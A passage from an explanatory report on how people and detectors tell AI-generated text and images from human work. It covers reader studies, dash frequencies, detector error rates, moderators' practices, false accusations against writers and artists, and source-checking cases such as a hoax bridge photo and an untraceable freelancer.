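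Without feedback, expert 3 could not tell that the rule had stopped working. The expert's "AI" verdicts were still reliable, since 89 of the 92 articles they labeled AI over the five rounds were AI-generated. Their "human" verdicts were much less reliable.

### Why thousands of earlier readers did no better than chance

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) had already shown that ordinary readers can do badly at spotting AI-written text. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites, some of them written by language models of the GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was still only 51.6% when they were paid for correct answers and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether it was right.

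The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than they would by chance, so they weren't guessing at random. They must have shared some rules that didn't work. The researchers compared the features that made readers say "AI" with the features that AI profiles actually had.

| Feature of the profile | Effect on readers | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | More likely to say "AI" | AI: odds 23% higher |
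| Repetition | More likely to say "AI" | AI: odds 47% higher |
| Grammatical mistakes | More likely to say "AI" | A person: odds of AI 15% lower |
| Long words, rare word pairs | More likely to say "AI" | Usually a person |
| "I" and "my", mentions of family | More likely to say "human" | Nothing either way |

Russell and colleagues found that their novices made two of these same errors, about grammar and unusual words. But bad rules were only part of the problem, because even readers who ignored every misleading feature would have had few useful cues. A separate group of 1,300 people marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without having to guess who had written them, and a simple program that used only those marks was right 58.8% of the time.

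Length probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because a dating profile has room for few clues, while a 700-word article has quotations, names, an opening and an ending. Experience matters too, since the four novices failed even with the long articles.

Feedback may also work better than the profile experiment suggests. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to learn the right answer after every text or only at the end. People began with wrong ideas about how rigid and readable AI text is. Immediate feedback helped them correct these ideas and judge their own ability more accurately. The experts never had such feedback, so they could probably have improved further.

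### Tests of readers since then

The models that fooled the novices date from 2024. No one seems to have run a comparable test of an expert panel on articles from the newest models, but several later studies are relevant.

The nearest equivalent involves only one reader. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers without knowing how many were by Claude. The reader was right about 108 (90%), mistaking 6 AI introductions for human and 6 human ones for AI. A skilled reader can therefore still do well on a more recent model, at least with academic prose. Showing how common that skill is would require many more readers.

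Members of the public still do badly at telling AI writing from human writing. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports on a Villanova University study of nearly 2,000 people. In one part, each person read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and picked the human one. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 52%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People who knew a lot of fiction did no better than others, but people with experience of AI systems did better.

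The abstract of *Bot or not* suggests why readers might score below 50%. In another experiment, 1,498 adults rated an AI-generated story as better and more absorbing than a human one. They also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a person had written. Readers who prefer the AI story and assume the better story is the human one will pick the wrong author. This explanation is an inference, but people make a similar mistake with well-proportioned AI faces.

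*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is frequently quoted but is much weaker evidence. It concludes that people cannot tell AI news from human news, based on 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people. But about 98% of the items were AI-generated, which leaves fewer than 50 judgements of human writing for comparison. The six models were older, the newest being GPT-4o. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five items, as the paper states, would have made more than 5,000 judgements. The study suggests that ordinary readers weren't very good at telling the two apart, but it can't rule out a slight ability.

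Expertise in a subject, which is different from knowing how models write, doesn't seem to help readers much in spotting AI text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. Spine surgeons could not tell which applicants' personal statements were AI-generated, and psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from an expert's.

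Some of the subtler clues probably still work. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 AI-generated short stories, which tended to over-explain their themes and follow tidy, single-track plots. Developers can fairly easily suppress a word that a model overuses, but predictable plots are harder to fix, so the experts' remarks about originality may stay useful longer than their word lists.

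### The conflicting evidence on dashes

The experts took an absence of dashes as a sign of AI, whereas Wikipedia's guide lists heavy use of them as one. Both can be right, because models vary widely in how often they use dashes, and so do the people they are compared with. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. The table compares some of the results with Freeburg's count for eight published human essays and Pew Research Center's count for web pages.

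| Source of the text | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 |
| Published human essays | 3.2 on average, from 0.3 to 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| English web pages, January 2023 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 |

GPT-4o used about seven times as many dashes as the average web page of early 2023, but only a quarter more than the published essays. The experts were comparing its articles with professional journalism, which is full of dashes, so GPT-4o's would hardly have stood out. A journalist who used many would have looked more human than the model did. Still, the absence of dashes was not a reliable cue, as the o1-pro article about the hidden planet shows.

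Wikipedia's editors compare a suspicious passage with encyclopedia articles and discussion comments, whose writers presumably use fewer dashes than essayists do. The models have also changed since the experts did their work. GPT-4.1 used more than twice as many dashes as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used far fewer than either. Each count comes from only about 10,000 words on ten topics, and the exact figures would vary with the user's request and the kind of writing.

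*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) explains why so many readers are suspicious of em dashes. Most keyboards have no key for the em dash, so people usually type one on purpose, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. The paper reports a rise in em dashes in medical preprints (papers posted before peer review), and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports a rise in US Congress press releases between 2021 and 2025. Like Pew's count, these trends are little help in judging a single document, especially since some word processors automatically turn two hyphens into an em dash.

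Dash spacing varies between models too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked recent models to identify which company's AI wrote a text and explain why. The models associated Claude with spaces around dashes, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the "and" in a list. These habits could help distinguish models, but many British publishers also put spaces around dashes.

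A blog post with no dashes could therefore be by a person, Llama or a recent GPT model, and one with ten could be by GPT-4.1 or a person who likes dashes.

### Detectors on the same articles

Russell and colleagues also ran the 300 articles through detectors including Pangram, Binoculars and GPTZero, a commercial classifier. They used each detector's recommended cut-off, and tried two cut-offs for Binoculars.

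| Judge | o1-pro articles caught | AI articles missed, all rounds | Human articles called AI, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' majority vote | 97% | 1 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Pangram | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| GPTZero | 77% | 24 | 1 |
| Binoculars, ordinary cut-off | 73% | 50 | 2 |
| Binoculars, strict cut-off | 10% | 90 | 0 |

Pangram made six errors and the experts' vote made one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best single expert made 12, so even then Pangram was a better choice than one skilled reader. But the experts could explain what had made them suspicious, which matters when someone has to answer an accusation.

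These readers were also slow and expensive. The researchers paid each reader about $2.82 per article, or $14 for a vote of five, and a reader got through roughly 8 to 12 articles an hour. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking a 751-word text, the average length in their collection, at about 38 cents with Pangram's latest version and under 3 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How reliable detectors are now

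Asking a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated used to be a poor method. On Russell and colleagues' articles, GPT-4o missed more than a quarter of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the human-written ones. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models and found that the best recent ones now match Pangram. At the same very low false positive rate, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, though the paper's main claim is that Pangram's competitors have caught up.

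Not every chatbot is this accurate. On a smaller sample, the cheap open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mislabeled about 14% of the fully human texts as AI-generated, while Claude Fable 5.2 mislabeled none. If a tenth of texts were AI-generated, only about 41% of the texts DeepSeek flagged would actually be AI-generated.

Several groups have measured false positives on writing that is almost certainly human. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written research abstracts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts.

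| Test | Detector | Human texts called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram | 0 of 200 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | GPTZero | 0 of 200 |

The false-positive rate may be higher on new material. Desai and colleagues collected news articles published after all the models had come out, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 that Pangram had classified as human-written. Nobody knows who wrote those four or so articles, and they may be AI-generated texts that Pangram missed. With either detector, an "AI" verdict on a whole article is now strong evidence that AI wrote it, even if AI articles are fairly rare.

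Detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared four in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic writing by non-native English speakers, all of it from before ChatGPT. Some flagged under 1% of the documents as AI-written, and others flagged nearly all of them. Detectors that rely on simple word statistics did worst, often mistaking this kind of English for machine text.

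A "mixed" verdict is also much weaker evidence of AI writing than an "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on its own collection of essays, and both rarely labeled human-written essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "mixed" labels were counted.

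Detectors now miss AI text more often than they label human writing as AI-generated. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports that the share of AI-rewritten abstracts Pangram labeled human depended strongly on which model rewrote them.

Disagreements between detectors probably reflect missed AI texts too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compares GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 human, but it labelled only 10 of the other 500 AI. This comparison alone can't show which detector was right. But on Russell and colleagues' articles, whose origins were known, GPTZero missed 24 AI articles and mislabelled only one human article, so it was probably missing AI text in the newspapers as well.

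Human drafts that a model has polished are the hardest to catch. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, including some texts in which the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. On their smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 caught 81% of the human-planned texts that a model had written or edited, and ProseLens, a detector built for this purpose, caught 48%.

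## Moderators and reviewers who act on a suspicion

The nine newspaper readers lost nothing when they answered wrongly. When a forum moderator is wrong, an honest member can lose a post or an account, and a writer who is publicly accused can lose a book deal. Moderators and reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so they can keep using a bad rule for a long time.

### What Reddit's moderators looked for

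Volunteers moderate Reddit's forums and enforce each forum's own rules. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 of these moderators, all from forums that restrict AI content. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, so the findings reflect early practice with early tools. At that time about 4% of forums had a rule about AI, but 20% of the largest 1% did.

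The last column below is an inference, since the moderators weren't asked for innocent explanations.

| What they checked | Moderators who mentioned it | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the content | 12 | A text that keeps repeating one point | A writer with little to say |
| The poster's account and history | 6 | A post unlike the same person's replies | A careful draft beside hasty replies |
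| The forum's usual style | 4 | An oddly formal answer on a history forum | A newcomer |
| Facts | 4 | A 16th-century French painter nobody knows | A bad source |

These counts show what moderators talked about, but nobody has measured how often each cue led them to the right answer. Lloyd and colleagues left out the exact phrases because a published list would help people avoid them.

Account cues have one advantage over cues in the text, which is that better generators don't change an account's age. Moderators were already using account age and history to catch spam bots before ChatGPT existed. But people can manufacture a history. A moderator of r/news described an influence operation whose accounts had first built up karma, Reddit's reputation points, with automated comments. Account cues also work against honest newcomers, who have no history to show.

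Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into detectors. One from r/WritingPrompts, where members write short stories, had tried a tool that flagged every poem as AI and did badly on comments of about 100 words. Since then, detectors have become much better at judging whole articles, but a short comment still contains less evidence than an article.

A moderator of r/AskHistorians explained that people can paste in a chatbot's answer almost instantly, but a volunteer has to read all of it. At 200 words a minute, a 600-word answer takes three minutes to read, before anyone looks up a fact. Seven moderators relied on members to report posts, which saves time but encourages members to accuse one another. A moderator of r/politics considered such accusations uncivil.

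### Readers who accuse a book

Amazon's reviewers can't remove a book, but their accusations appear beside the author's name. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, in February and March 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) passed the cut-off. Two of those made no such accusation, including one from 2018 that speculated about who had really written the book.

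Dibia had two models sort the other 36 by the main reason they gave.

| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style, such as em dashes and groups of three | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor grammar or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as faulty pictures | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

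Four reviewers treated bad writing as a sign of AI, while the expert newspaper readers treated perfect grammar as one. Dibia points out that some of the books may come from older or cheaper models, but the reviewers may also have been wrong.

The suspicion was concentrated in books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews accused the book of being AI-written. In every other category the share was below 6%. Subject matter seems to affect how readers explain a disappointing book. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% for gardening, history and self-help books. Another possible explanation is that books about AI are more likely to contain AI text. Self-published books drew more suspicion than books from established publishers, which fits this second explanation, but Dibia's data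 can't separate the two.

The study can't give a false positive rate because nobody knows which of the 78 books a model wrote. Two accusations were certainly wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The published counts imply that 223 of the critical reviews were of books published before 2023, so about 0.9% of those reviews made a false accusation. For newer books, 34 of 640 reviews (5.3%) accused the author of using AI. If reviewers falsely accused newer books at the same rate, roughly six of the 34 accusations would be wrong.

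The real number could be much higher. Some reviews of the older books date from before ChatGPT, when nobody would have blamed it, and readers are probably quicker to suspect a recent book. Dibia chose not to use a detector. In a test the paper cites, leading detectors flagged 97% of literary prose from a directly prompted model but only 3% from a model trained further on one author's books, so a "human" result would prove little.

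Eight books drew accusations of AI use from at least two reviewers each, and for four of them someone also pointed to a specific sign of it. Reviewers of a gardening colouring book, for instance, noticed leaves growing out of a character's head. Reviewers can read each other's comments, so agreement alone is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Three people who had to defend their work

Rui Araizumi, a Japanese manga illustrator, posted pictures in an unfamiliar style in 2023, and people accused the artist of selling AI art at Comiket, a comics fair in Tokyo. Araizumi replied with screenshots of layered working files and videos of the drawing process, which Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art, proves claims false* (2023) treats as proof. The accusers were misled by a change from earlier work, which moderators also look for in a poster's history. Artists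 experiment, so a new style is weaker evidence of AI use than a sudden improvement in a forum member's prose.

A resemblance to AI output misled some users about a picture by Sean Dove, a freelance artist for the video game Fortnite. The picture was inspired by Marty McFly from *Back to the Future*, and they thought it looked like the popular AI filter that imitates the animation company Studio Ghibli. Dove revealed the layers one by one, and Push Square's *Fortnite Artist Fights Back Against Generative AI Accusations from Fans* (2025) concluded that the work was original. But Dove had taken the clocks in the background from Google Images and admitted that one of them might be AI-generated.

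An artist's own work can also look AI-generated because generators have learned from it. According to Bleeding Cool, people often accuse the illustrator Stanley Lau, known as Artgerm, of using AI because users of image generators so often make pictures based on his work.

The third case is a dispute, now over, about whether AI wrote the Caine Prize's winning story, Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter". The accusation relied on the detector Pangram, which flagged everything except a quotation from another writer's poem. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that the prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, said The Atlantic contacted her on a Friday and published its article that Sunday. Vauhini Vara, who wrote the article, replied that Pangram's own research showed the detector was rarely wrong.

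The prize's staff interviewed Kundizeza and examined the metadata of his drafts, which is information stored in the files about their history. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that they let the award stand in November. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) reports that they found "no evidence" of generative AI use.

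This result is compatible with the low false positive rates measured for Pangram. The tests behind those rates relied heavily on material such as research abstracts and news articles, so the rate could be higher for kinds of writing they mostly left out. Even a very accurate detector will flag a few human-written stories if people run it on thousands, and those are the ones that become news. The score was a good reason to ask Kundizeza questions, and his drafts and answers were evidence that the detector couldn't take into account.

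### Drafts and live drawing

Drafts don't always clear a writer of suspicion. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through the AI detector Pangram. The novelist had shown 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman argues that such documents prove little because writers can use AI throughout revision. That is true of finished drafts, but a file's detailed editing history is harder to fake, and an interviewer can ask the writer why a scene changed.

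In Chinese online communities where customers commission anime-style pictures, someone who suspects an artist of using AI can challenge them to an "AI duidu", a public bet in which the artist draws live on video. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries for *But Can You Draw It Live?*.

Each side usually gives an intermediary two or three times the price of the commission. The accuser often reveals the subject only after the stream starts, so the artist can't prepare an AI picture in advance. Experienced customers and recognised artists then compare the live drawing with the disputed one and vote on whether AI made the original. In one case, 157 of 202 voters voted against the artist.

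The test shows whether an artist could have made the picture, which is only indirect evidence that they did. It works best against someone who can't draw at that level. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass, and so can someone who hires a better artist. An honest artist can fail because of nerves. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, said that early mockery had broken their concentration, and lost. Another learned only after losing that drawing the picture by hand hadn't been enough to win.

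Artists can't easily decline a bet either, because many people take a refusal as a confession, though one accuser objected that plenty of artists are socially anxious. No artist won any of the bets the interviewees joined. Many fell through, and accusers won nearly all the rest. An intermediary suggested that people rarely challenge artists whose work looks sound, which would explain these results if most accusations were correct. Voters who share the accuser's suspicions would also explain them, and no independent record shows who was guilty.

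### Who is suspected most

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether an author's apparent gender, race or nationality affects suspicion of AI use. About 940 Americans in three experiments judged press releases by invented freelancers, whose names and photographs signalled these traits. People wrote all the press releases, but the researchers made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rare synonyms, such as "affable" for "friendly".

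| Freelancers compared | Judged to have used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Statistically significant |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | Could be chance |
| East Asian and white American men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Significant at first, but not in an analysis that included writing style |

The writer's identity had a modest effect, and the evidence about East Asian writers is only suggestive. Participants were much less willing to hire freelancers whose text they suspected was AI-generated. They rated their willingness at around 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure it was AI. The drop was similar for every group. Part of this link may run the other way, since a reader who dislikes a text may be quicker to suspect AI.

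Detection software has produced larger gaps. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds each word. Learners with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, so their prose has low perplexity, as machine text does. Moderators who pasted posts into detectors in the summer of 2023 may well have been using tools with this flaw.

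Detectors aren't always biased against non-native writers. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison with Czech essays and found that non-native writers' prose was less predictable than that of native schoolchildren. Czech has many word endings, so learners make many grammatical errors, which make their words harder to predict. Three kinds of detector showed no systematic bias against these writers. In English, whether the bias appears still depends on the detector.

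The evidence on autistic writers is thinner. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. The gap is small, and few people would use that detector today. Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused over schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

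After the Kundizeza article, some African writers suggested that people mostly accuse non-white authors of using AI. Two other prize disputes in 2026 involved a Trinidadian and a Canadian-Haitian writer. Three cases can't establish a pattern without a count of the other prizewinners journalists had checked, but the question is reasonable because early detectors often mistook non-native English for AI text.

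### The case for strict rules, and the case against

Supporters of a strict ban say it protects what members came for. One r/WritingPrompts moderator explained that the forum exists for writers to practise, which a member who pastes in a chatbot's story hasn't done. Supporters also consider a ban useful even if moderators miss many violations, because it tells well-meaning members what the community expects. Seven of the 15 moderators thought that AI posts had become less common after their forums adopted rules. Most participants in the drawing bets likewise thought that the risk of a public challenge deterred people from secretly using AI, though they accepted that a live drawing can't prove anything for certain.

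The evidence for deterrence is weak. It rests on the moderators' impressions, and they may have noticed fewer AI posts because the posts had become harder to recognise. One moderator pointed out that bots don't read rules. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study that found an AI ban on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, reduced both the number and the quality of posts.

Opponents of enforcement based on cues stress the harm to honest members, which is larger than a low error rate suggests. If a moderator wrongly flagged 1% of human posts at random, someone who wrote 100 posts would have a 63% chance of at least one false accusation. In practice the errors fall mostly on people whose ordinary style resembles AI, so a few members would be accused repeatedly. Most of the moderators were confident in their cues and unaware that the cues might be biased. There is also no good way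 to undo the damage. Shen and colleagues found that the art community put far more effort into exposing suspects than into restoring the reputations of those it had wrongly accused. One accused artist reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case.

Suspicion also makes work for everyone else. Cindy Shen, a communication professor who studies misinformation, told UC Davis, her university, that people once saved mental effort by believing what they saw. She calls default scepticism "so inefficient" because individuals must question everything while the cause lies in the wider system. She compares online information to a reservoir that a few polluters can spoil for everybody, and wants platforms and governments to do more. She doesn't estimate how much extra effort scepticism takes.

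People also mistake real images for AI-generated ones. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people saw only photographs of real faces. Most of them confidently called many of the faces fake.

Much of the disagreement goes away in forums that can judge a post by its quality. An inaccurate answer on a history forum deserves removal whoever wrote it, and Wikipedia's editors can likewise delete unsupported sentences. Forums for practising a craft have to consider authorship, because even a good story defeats their purpose if a chatbot wrote it. These forums have the strongest reason for a ban, but their members also have the most to lose from a false accusation. A strict rule there is easier to defend if moderators apply it cautiously.

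### How careful moderators proceed

The moderators interviewed in 2023 had some ways to limit the harm from mistaken suspicions. On r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue with them, a moderator who distrusted detectors used several layers of checks and said, "We always try to talk to the user." On r/explainlikeimfive, moderators sometimes watched an account for a while before banning it. Several moderators also made allowances for partial use of AI. One from r/AskHistorians would have accepted an answer that an expert wrote in German and translated with ChatGPT, because the ideas were the expert's own.

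An artist's or writer's past work is useful evidence if the accuser looks at it before making an accusation. Willison (2024) quotes an artist, wrongly accused based on a "detection site", who asked people to compare an artist's portfolio with the disputed picture first. A match with work from before 2022 is good evidence of innocence, but a mismatch is only a reason to ask the person about it, as Araizumi's case shows. The Caine Prize will now raise some of these questions earlier by asking publishers and shortlisted writers to declare any use of AI.

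A second check can greatly reduce false accusations and takes little time. Suppose a forum receives 200 posts a day, 20 of them AI-generated, and its moderators, going on first impressions, flag 80% of the AI posts and 5% of the human ones. They would flag 16 AI posts and 9 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged posts would be human-written. If they then looked at the history of those 25 accounts and messaged the posters, they might clear 90% of the people who wrote their own posts and wrongly clear 20% of those who used AI. About 13 AI posts and one human post would remain. The forum would miss a few more AI posts, but only about 7% of its removals would be mistakes.

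These figures are invented, and they apply only if the second check is wrong in different cases from the first. A moderator who suspects a post because of its formal style, and then counts the member's equally formal older posts as confirmation, has only repeated the first check. Older posts in the same style should count in the member's favour.

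## Checking the source of a photograph and a magazine article

A good second check is to look for evidence outside the image or article itself. Members of r/RealOrAI seldom mentioned doing this, but such evidence was decisive in two cases from 2025, the Lancaster bridge picture and a magazine feature whose interviewees nobody could find.

### The bridge in Lancaster

The earthquake that prompted the hoax had a magnitude of 3.3 and shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District on the night of Wednesday 3 December 2025. A picture posted on social media soon afterwards showed Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster, with part of its wall missing and rubble on the ground. According to Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, Network Rail learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and fully reopened the line at about 2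 a.m. The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland.

Network Rail stopped the trains before it knew whether the picture was genuine. Staff treated it like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public, according to a written answer by the rail minister, Lord Hendy, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). In such cases they slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while comparing the report with drivers' accounts, security cameras and sensors on the structure. This was sensible even if the staff strongly suspected a hoax, because running a train onto a broken viaduct could kill people, which is far worse than a 90-minute delay.

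It is unclear who first doubted the picture. A BBC reporter went to the bridge and found it undamaged, and the BBC also ran the picture through a chatbot and identified signs of AI generation. Naomi Owusu, who runs the publishing platform Tickaroo, pointed out more signs to the newspaper Metro. She said the light was unnaturally intense, a hole in the foreground didn't fit the rest of the scene, and the fallen stones looked "oddly fresh". She also said a nearby house seemed to be in the wrong place and a metal fence that normally stands there was missing.

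The house is the strongest of these signs. Flash or a street lamp can produce harsh light, newly fallen stones are fresh, and a collapse could flatten a fence, but an earthquake of this size doesn't move a house. Only someone who knew the spot or looked it up could have noticed that the house was in the wrong place. Owusu said that no single detail proved the picture was fake.

The inspection proved that the bridge was intact, but it didn't show how the picture was made. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) calls it an AI-edited photo, while 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) calls it a suspected AI-generated picture. Two weeks after the earthquake, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, still described the picture's precise origin as unverified. British Transport Police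 knew of the incident but weren't investigating. The uncertainty about the picture's origin hardly mattered to the railway, because the picture was false whatever software produced it.

### Tracing a picture

Someone at home, unable to inspect the bridge, could have tried a reverse image search. The user uploads a picture to a service such as Google Lens, which converts it into a numerical summary and looks for indexed pictures with similar summaries. If the hoaxer had edited a real photograph, the search might have found the original, showing the same house and an unbroken wall. If a generator had made the whole scene, there would have been no original.

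A reverse image search that finds no match is weak evidence either way. A genuine photograph taken ten minutes earlier would also have no match, because search engines take time to index new pictures.

Reverse image search works best on old pictures with new captions. In September 2025 the news site Business Insider deleted dozens of personal essays because it doubted their authors' identities. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* describes several photographs that reverse searches traced to other sources. One author, "Tim Stevensen", supplied a picture supposedly of himself with his daughters, but it showed a man who had written about his step-daughters for a London newspaper. Another claimed to have bought a house near Houston in 2019 for $245,000. The picture showed a new house in Dallas, on sale that summer for $379,000, and photographs of its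 supposed interior had appeared months earlier in a Kenya-based Facebook group.

These photographs may all have been real. A reader who checked them for malformed hands or strange shadows would have found nothing wrong and might have trusted the essays more as a result.

The pages that contain the matching pictures are better evidence than an AI summary above the search results. After a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon in November 2025, Google Lens's summary described a fake picture of an injured man as a still from a BBC report, and Grok called the same picture apparently genuine. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported both errors in *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). The Google Lens summary linked to a BBC article about the attack, where a reader could have looked for the picture.

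The next step is to find the earliest posting. Some search tools sort matches by date, and on a social network a user can search for the caption and work back through the copies. The aim is to find the person who took the picture and can say where they took it. A credit that names only a platform doesn't identify that person. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) reports that five British news organisations published pictures that were very likely AI-generated. Four of them credited the pictures to X, and The Times gave no source for the one it used. There is no sign that any of the five had evidence beyond the posts on X, so seeing the same ruins in all five was not confirmation that the pictures were real.

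Confirming a photograph requires another one, taken by a different person from a different position. How much its absence matters depends on how long people have had to take one. Suppose a viewer initially gives the bridge picture a 50% chance of being real, and a real collapse has a 10% chance of producing a second photograph online by half past midnight and a 99% chance by noon. If a search at half past midnight finds no second photograph, the probability that the picture is real falls only to 47%. If a search at noon finds none, it falls to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why Network Rail couldn't wait for evidence to appear online.

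The viewer can also compare the picture with the real place. Full Fact's *Fake image of ‘anti-Reform’ rally in Wigan shared ahead of by-election* shows that the large square full of protesters doesn't exist. The picture included the Galleries shopping centre, which developers had already demolished, and much of the surrounding area was a closed construction site. Street-level photographs on mapping sites help with this, but they can be years old. Someone relying on old ones might have seen the shopping centre still standing and concluded that the landmark was right.

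### An untraceable freelancer

In early August 2025, somebody using the name Margaux Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, editor of the new reportage magazine Dispatch. It was about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators trained with human remains. Furedi thought the email sounded like ChatGPT but would otherwise have been a perfect proposal. The trade publication Press Gazette reported the exchange in its investigation *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025).

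The town of Gravemont does not exist. Furedi found no trace of it online and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard replied that the town "doesn't advertise itself" and that public records requests had helped piece the story together. Furedi asked to see the requests, but Blanchard ignored this and named a fee in the next email.

Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which found that at least six publications had already published Blanchard's work.

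| Publication | Subject | Who could not be traced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | Couples who marry inside online games | A Chicago wedding officiant, "Jessica Hu" | Removed two weeks after publication in May |
| Business Insider | Two essays about parenthood and work | The author | Removed two and a half hours after Press Gazette's questions |
| Index on Censorship | Journalists in Guatemala | The experts quoted | Withdrawn after the questions |
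| Cone Magazine | Independent streetwear | Two fashion executives | Removed within hours of the questions |
| SFGate | Disneyland enthusiasts | An influencer with "over 100,000 followers" | Removed after Press Gazette's report |
| Naked Politics | Young people's mental health care | The experts quoted | Removed after the site's own review |

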